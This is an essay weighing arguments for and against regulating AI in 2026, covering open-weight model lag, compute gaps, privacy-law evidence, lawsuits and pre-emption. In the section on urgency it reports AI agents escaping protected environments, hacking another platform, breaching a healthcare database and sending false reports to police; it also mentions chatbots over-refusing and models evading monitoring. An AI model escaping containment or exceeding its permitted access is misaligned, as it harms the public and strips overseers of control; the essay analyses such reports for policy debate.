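Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers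 can tune their models to questions they have seen.

Opponents of regulation can argue that, with a 93-day lag between closed and open-weight models, a rule covering only closed models could keep an ability out of general circulation for about three months. An American ban on open-weight models would not remove the best one, which is Chinese. Supporters can treat the three months as a warning period, in which governments test a closed model and learn what anyone may soon be able to download. They can add that companies choose whether to release open-weight models, and a government can forbid or delay each release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a government with access to those might get a longer warning.

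Both sides can also use the figures for computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. This comparison covers only two sites, but the gap between the two countries' chip industries is also large. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

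Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to American export controls. If they are right, a government rule has held back a large and determined state, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules cannot affect AI. The lag also suggests that America could slow down somewhat without China overtaking it immediately. Policy could narrow the gap, however. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

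Despite the shortage, China's best open-weight model is only three months behind. Chinese companies also use foreign cloud services to rent chips they cannot buy. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts China's access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site.

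The lag may still grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's output). All this is more consistent with rules delaying AI than with rules having no effect. A delay of a few months is much more useful if governments have planned how to use it.

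### Innovation, the national lead and freedom

Opponents of regulation also say that a rule can work and still cost too much. Writing for the Hoover Institution, the leaders of its programme on prosperity call AI a global race, fear that America will fall behind while it debates, and complain that those who want tighter rules "assume the United States operates in a vacuum". China's shortage of computing power makes the threat less urgent than it sounds, but if model scores are the better guide, America's lead is only three months.

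*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a more careful case that does not depend on rivalry with China. It argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and soon become brittle. The article prefers the common law, the general principles that judges develop case by case, such as liability for negligence. This approach defends doing less while still leaving victims with a remedy. But courts usually act after the damage, once a victim can identify someone to sue. That may be good enough when a chatbot gives one customer bad advice, but it is little help against a harm too large for any company to pay for.

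The best evidence that technology rules burden small companies comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Using an economic model, they estimated that the long-run value of apps to users fell by about a third. The study measures the losses that a jeopardy argument would cite, but it does not put a value on the privacy gained.

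In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. These effects had mostly faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers.

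These results apply best to small companies that build products on top of AI models. Like app developers, they may have little money for lawyers, and a fixed compliance cost could put them out of business. The results are much less relevant to a law that covers only the few companies training the most advanced models, which already spend enormous sums. Such a law might still entrench those companies if newcomers had to comply before they had any revenue. Legislators can reduce that risk by exempting small developers, but the exemption would also cover a small developer with a dangerous model.

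Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who testified at the last of the Senate hearings, is more worried about control. Her 2025 essay, *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*, borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's contrast between dynamism, in which many people try things and learn from the results, and stasis, in which an authority tries to control change. Toner takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but she is concerned that many favoured remedies, such as restricting who may build the most capable systems, rely on centralised control, and that whoever holds it could become a danger too.

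Her concern resembles Hayek's about the welfare state. It applies more to a single licensed national project, which gives a few officials and executives a monopoly, than to a rule requiring companies to publish their test results, which gives outsiders more information.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reply to the innovation argument by denying that safety always slows progress. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now while building the capacity to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. This answers the objection for the early measures, but once a government uses that capacity to stop a profitable model, someone has to bear the cost.

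### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics favour regulation but think its supporters are worrying about the wrong things. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) is about "impossible AI", its term for systems sold for tasks they cannot perform. The paper warns against "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that feeds on the exaggerated claims it attacks. It argues that rules aimed at the "wishful worries" of a mythical technology will not protect anyone from the "actual agonies" of the real one. In this argument from distraction, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that faulty systems already cause.

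Part of the argument depends on the larger dangers being mythical, which was easier to believe in 2024 than it is after two more years of progress. The rest is a testable claim about attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, then asked how worried the participants were about various dangers.

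The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more. This is good evidence against the idea that the public can only worry a fixed amount, so that fear of extinction must reduce concern about biased or faulty systems.

Survey respondents can worry about several dangers at once, but a legislature has limited time to work on them. A committee that spends an afternoon on extinction risk cannot spend it on faulty software, even if every member worries about both. Researchers testing this version of the argument would have to check hearings, budgets and bills to see whether work on one danger displaced work on the other.

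## Arguments that AI must be regulated now, at no real cost

On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing more advanced AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) states in its fourth paragraph that "Defendants must be stopped." It alleges that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX are endangering the public and so breaking California's law on unfair competition.

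This is the imminent-danger thesis at its bluntest, though the plaintiffs don't use Hirschman's label.

### How close is the danger?

The complaint relies on recent incidents and on the companies' statements. In July, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to find out. Other agents got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

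The incidents are strong evidence that companies cannot reliably contain their agents, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because breaking into a database is far easier than defeating humanity. Amodei's 25 percent is one person's guess, though he knows more about these systems than most people. The order would bind only five companies, so development could continue elsewhere.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned a parliamentary committee about AI on November 30. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he says that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree that humans must keep control, developers must disclose risks and incidents, independent experts must check developers' work, and AI must serve good purposes.

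Burnham was more guarded in person. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he said he did not want to alarm anybody, and read from a letter by the government's AI Security Institute. The Institute believed that AI's abilities could exceed people's ability to control them, but it remained "highly uncertain". The official statement is firmer than the advice behind it. Burnham's timetable also seems inconsistent with his warning. He hopes to reach an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, which may be too late if the tipping point is only months away.

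The most useful outside evidence on urgency comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right for the models of July. But their main reason was the models' limited abilities, not the adequacy of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

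METR's first review was light, based only on Anthropic's internal report. METR had much more access for its second, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

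The letter that Burnham read from is less reassuring about future models. As Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, the AI Security Institute's director and research director wrote that there is no known way to make sure a model consistently behaves as its developers intend. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. That lack of evidence does not show that the techniques will fail.

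None of this supports the claim that July's models were about to cause a catastrophe. But if the reason not to worry is that the models are weak, it will stop applying as they improve, and better safety techniques may not be ready by then. That is a good argument for acting soon, although nobody can say how soon.

### When mistakes cannot be corrected

Hirschman advised reformers to stop raising alarm, and he trusted governments that work in small steps to notice when a policy backfires and correct it. People who fear extinction from AI deny that this applies to AI, because nobody would be left to make the correction. Much of the disagreement about urgency is over whether mistakes with AI could be corrected.

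Suppose regulating now costs $50 billion in delayed products and removes a danger that is 10 percent likely. If the damage would be repairable and cost $200 billion, waiting has an expected cost of $20 billion, so the government should wait. If the damage would be permanent and cost $10 trillion, waiting has an expected cost of $1 trillion. Regulation would then be worthwhile even if the danger were only 1 percent likely.

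The figures are invented, but they show why two people can agree about the probability of a disaster and still disagree about whether to wait. They also show how much the case against waiting depends on the harm being permanent. The harm from the hacked database in Australia was repairable, and governments can learn from such harms in the way Hirschman expected.

Drastic measures may also be irreversible, which is a good reply to the argument from permanence. A worldwide halt would probably require someone to control the supply of AI chips. Supporters sometimes compare this to controls on uranium, but uranium has few uses apart from bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor the fuel without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and nobody has found a way to identify only the dangerous ones without invading everyone else's privacy. A government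 with that much power over computing might also use it to stay in office permanently.

If a halt reduced the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 2 percent but created a 4 percent chance of permanent dictatorship, the chance of an irreversible disaster would rise from 5 percent to about 6. If it created only a 1 percent chance of dictatorship, the total would fall to about 3. This counts the two outcomes as equally bad, which many people would dispute. A campaigner for a halt who estimates only the risk of extinction can't tell whether a halt would raise or lower the total.

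Few proposals go that far. A legislature can repeal a duty to report incidents, and a company can end a pause in training. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, after Florida asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight.

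Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the idea that governments have only one shot at regulating AI. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, they recall that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the boilers, which exploded. They argue that lawmakers may be making a similar mistake about AI and should expect to revise their rules. This is sensible advice, but revision would come too late if AI caused human extinction. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also concede that rules, once made, tend to persist.

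Waiting is also irreversible, to a lesser degree. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can change a technology early on but do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it is too entrenched to change easily. The dilemma is a reason to start early with measures that are easy to undo, but a poor reason to adopt irreversible ones.

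### Is it a false choice?

Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The Dual Imperative* (2024) that AI needs both innovation and regulation. The manuscript is headed "Innovation and Regulation – a False Choice". The phrase "false choice" is popular, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford uses it in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) against the view that stricter rules inevitably hold back technology. Lord Holmes, the sponsor of an AI bill in Britain, told a Fortune conference that the idea of having to choose was "complete nonsense".

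Hirschman distrusted this phrase because reformers who believe it stop looking for the conflict. Carvão, for example, lists China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI among the frameworks that protect innovation, because companies would have to pass a security assessment before offering a service. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, cites the final version of the same rules as a case where policymakers ignored a cost. Zhang says that one article forbids so many kinds of output that it amounts to a standard of zero risk, and that companies unable to meet this standard make their chatbots refuse more questions.

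Zhang borrows the word "nirvana" from the economist Harold Demsetz, who criticised people for calling the real world inefficient because it falls short of an ideal one. One version of this mistake, the "free lunch" fallacy, is to count a proposal's benefits but not its costs, which is very close to Hirschman's synergy illusion. The remedy is to compare the costs and benefits of a rule with those of the available alternatives, including doing nothing.

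Zhang's own case has gaps. The essay does not measure how many useful answers Chinese users lost or how much harm the refusals prevented. Zhang also thinks that competition will push companies to make their systems safer, especially where users can see the improvement. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad recipes, but much less so for an ability to evade monitoring, which customers cannot see.

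Carvão describes a mechanism he calls a flywheel, in which regulation makes AI safer, safer AI attracts more users, more users attract investment, and investment pays for further innovation. He adds that a catastrophe would cause a backlash and could deprive people of the benefits of AI altogether.

The backlash argument can succeed even if regulation is costly. Suppose the benefits of AI over ten years are worth 100, and there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that makes governments ban it, wiping out all of them. The expected benefit is 90. A rule that costs 4 and reduces the chance of disaster to 3 percent raises the expected benefit to about 93, so safety and innovation support each other. If the same rule costs 10, the expected benefit falls to about 87. Whether the choice between safety and innovation is false therefore depends on how much the rule costs, a question people are less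 likely to ask if they accept the slogan.

More careful writers acknowledge that regulation has costs. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, also calls the trade-off misleading, but he recommends "low-cost procedural safeguards" and so accepts that safeguards cost something. Carvão has moved in the same direction. In a 2026 paper, he and his colleagues warn that poor rules can suppress innovation, protect established companies and drive business to places with fewer rules.

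Evidence that safety rules help innovation is weaker than advocates claim. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites evidence that 67 percent of participants in a pilot of an American framework for managing AI risk said it streamlined their work, that financial start-ups in a "regulatory sandbox" raised 15 percent more money, and that European AI investment grew by 80 percent. But the American framework is voluntary, and a sandbox offers firms a regulator's help while they test a product. Neither is much like a law that can stop a company from releasing a model. European investment might have grown faster or slower without the EU's rules.

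A convincing study would measure safety and innovation together. Researchers could take a law that applies only above a certain company size and compare firms just above the threshold with firms just below it, before and after the law took effect. If the regulated firms had fewer serious incidents and also launched as many products, or sold more to cautious customers such as hospitals, that would be evidence of synergy. Fewer incidents and fewer products would be evidence of a trade-off, though possibly a good one. Too few companies train the most advanced models for this method to work on them, so researchers would have to examine what each company delayed, what it fixed during the delay, and what it would otherwise have released.

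### Industries that predicted ruin

Supporters of regulation also appeal to history. The essay *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* takes its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous American cars. It argues that industries facing safety rules all deny the harm, then say that nobody knows enough to regulate, then say that customers will demand safety if they want it. Once the rules arrive, they find that compliance costs less than they predicted. The American car industry survived seat belt requirements, and drug companies survived a 1962 law that made them prove their products worked. The essay concludes that the technology industry should have to explain why its case is different.

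This argument is a milder version of the claim that history is on the reformers' side, since it treats the industry's adaptation as normal. It gives readers good reason to discount a company's forecast of its own ruin, because the company has an interest in making that forecast and would probably make it whether or not it was true.

But the examples are industries that still exist. If 20 industries predict that a rule will ruin them and 5 of them collapse, someone who looks only at the 15 that survived will conclude that such predictions are always false, when a quarter were right. To avoid this, a historian would start with a list of proposed rules, record what each industry predicted at the time, and follow every industry, including those that vanished.

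An industry's survival also does not show that regulation did no harm. The market for phone apps survived Europe's privacy law, but Janssen and colleagues found that the law drove out about a third of the apps. An industry can adapt while its customers lose products that nobody can now name. On the other hand, an industry's collapse may not be a loss if its products did more harm than good.

The drug example also has a selection problem. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in 10,000 or more children in countries that had approved it. The United States escaped because an official, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for more data. She was right, and the essay is right to honour her. But when a cautious official delays a harmless and useful drug, the patients who go without it are victims too, and they are much harder to find. The case is also weaker support for the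 1962 law than it seems, because Kelsey held the drug back under the older rules.

Seat belts and drug trials are poor comparisons for the lawsuit, which seeks an order to stop building more advanced AI models. A carmaker can adapt to a seat belt rule by fitting belts, but a company whose business is building those models cannot adapt to such an order in the same way. Campaigners who say that AI companies will cope with regulation, as every industry does, are defending a different policy from the one the plaintiffs want.

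### When deregulation is the reform

The two sides swap arguments when the proposed change is to remove rules. Abiri uses the perversity thesis against deregulation, arguing that dropping safeguards to win the AI race makes a country less secure. Abiri calls the belief that a country must do this "Regulation Sacrifice". Without safeguards, Abiri says, companies will produce better tools for propaganda and hacking, then put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and finally race to release systems that nobody can control.

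Promoters of deregulation also claim imminent danger. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The prospect of China winning soon makes the side effects of moving fast seem minor.

Abiri also uses the futility thesis, arguing that any lead gained through deregulation will soon disappear. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. A supporter of deregulation can conclude from the same figures that a country with such a small lead must not slow down. The disagreement depends on whether a lead of a few months matters much. It probably doesn't if AI advances steadily. But if AI begins to improve itself, as Burnham fears, the first country to build such a system might pull far ahead, and people who want to race could then cite his warning as well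 as people who want to stop. Even so, the lead would be of little use to a country that could not control what it had built.

The futility and perversity arguments conflict here, as they did in the debate over welfare. If dangerous abilities spread within months whatever a government does, its safeguards can't keep them from an adversary for long. Abiri's perversity argument is stronger as a claim that racing creates those abilities sooner, before anyone has prepared defences. One country's restraint would then help only as far as it also slowed the others or gave everyone time to prepare.

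Defenders of existing rules also use the jeopardy thesis. When the European Commission proposed revising the EU's AI Act, groups that had campaigned for the law warned that the change could undermine "hard-won protections", according to The Regulatory Review.

In the United States the fight is over pre-emption, in which a national law or order overrides the states' own rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and a proposal to withhold federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. Supporters of the moratorium said America would otherwise lose to China, but Congress rejected it. President Trump later sought to pre-empt state AI laws by executive order, in the name of national competitiveness. Such an order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws but cannot repeal them.

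By March 2026, the White House was promoting a national framework for AI (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). The states had not deferred to it by June, when Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) listed New York, Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut among the governments dealing with AI's risks. In mid-November, Congress had still not regulated AI, though Democrats who want it to do so had just won control (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

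Eight states also sued OpenAI in October, asking for an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. OpenAI had said after Florida's motion that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

A single national standard could spare companies from complying with fifty different laws, which would especially help small ones. But if Congress blocked the states' laws without passing a standard of its own, companies would have fewer rules to follow and the public would have less protection. Anyone who defends pre-emption as a way to regulate AI better should therefore say what the national standard would require.
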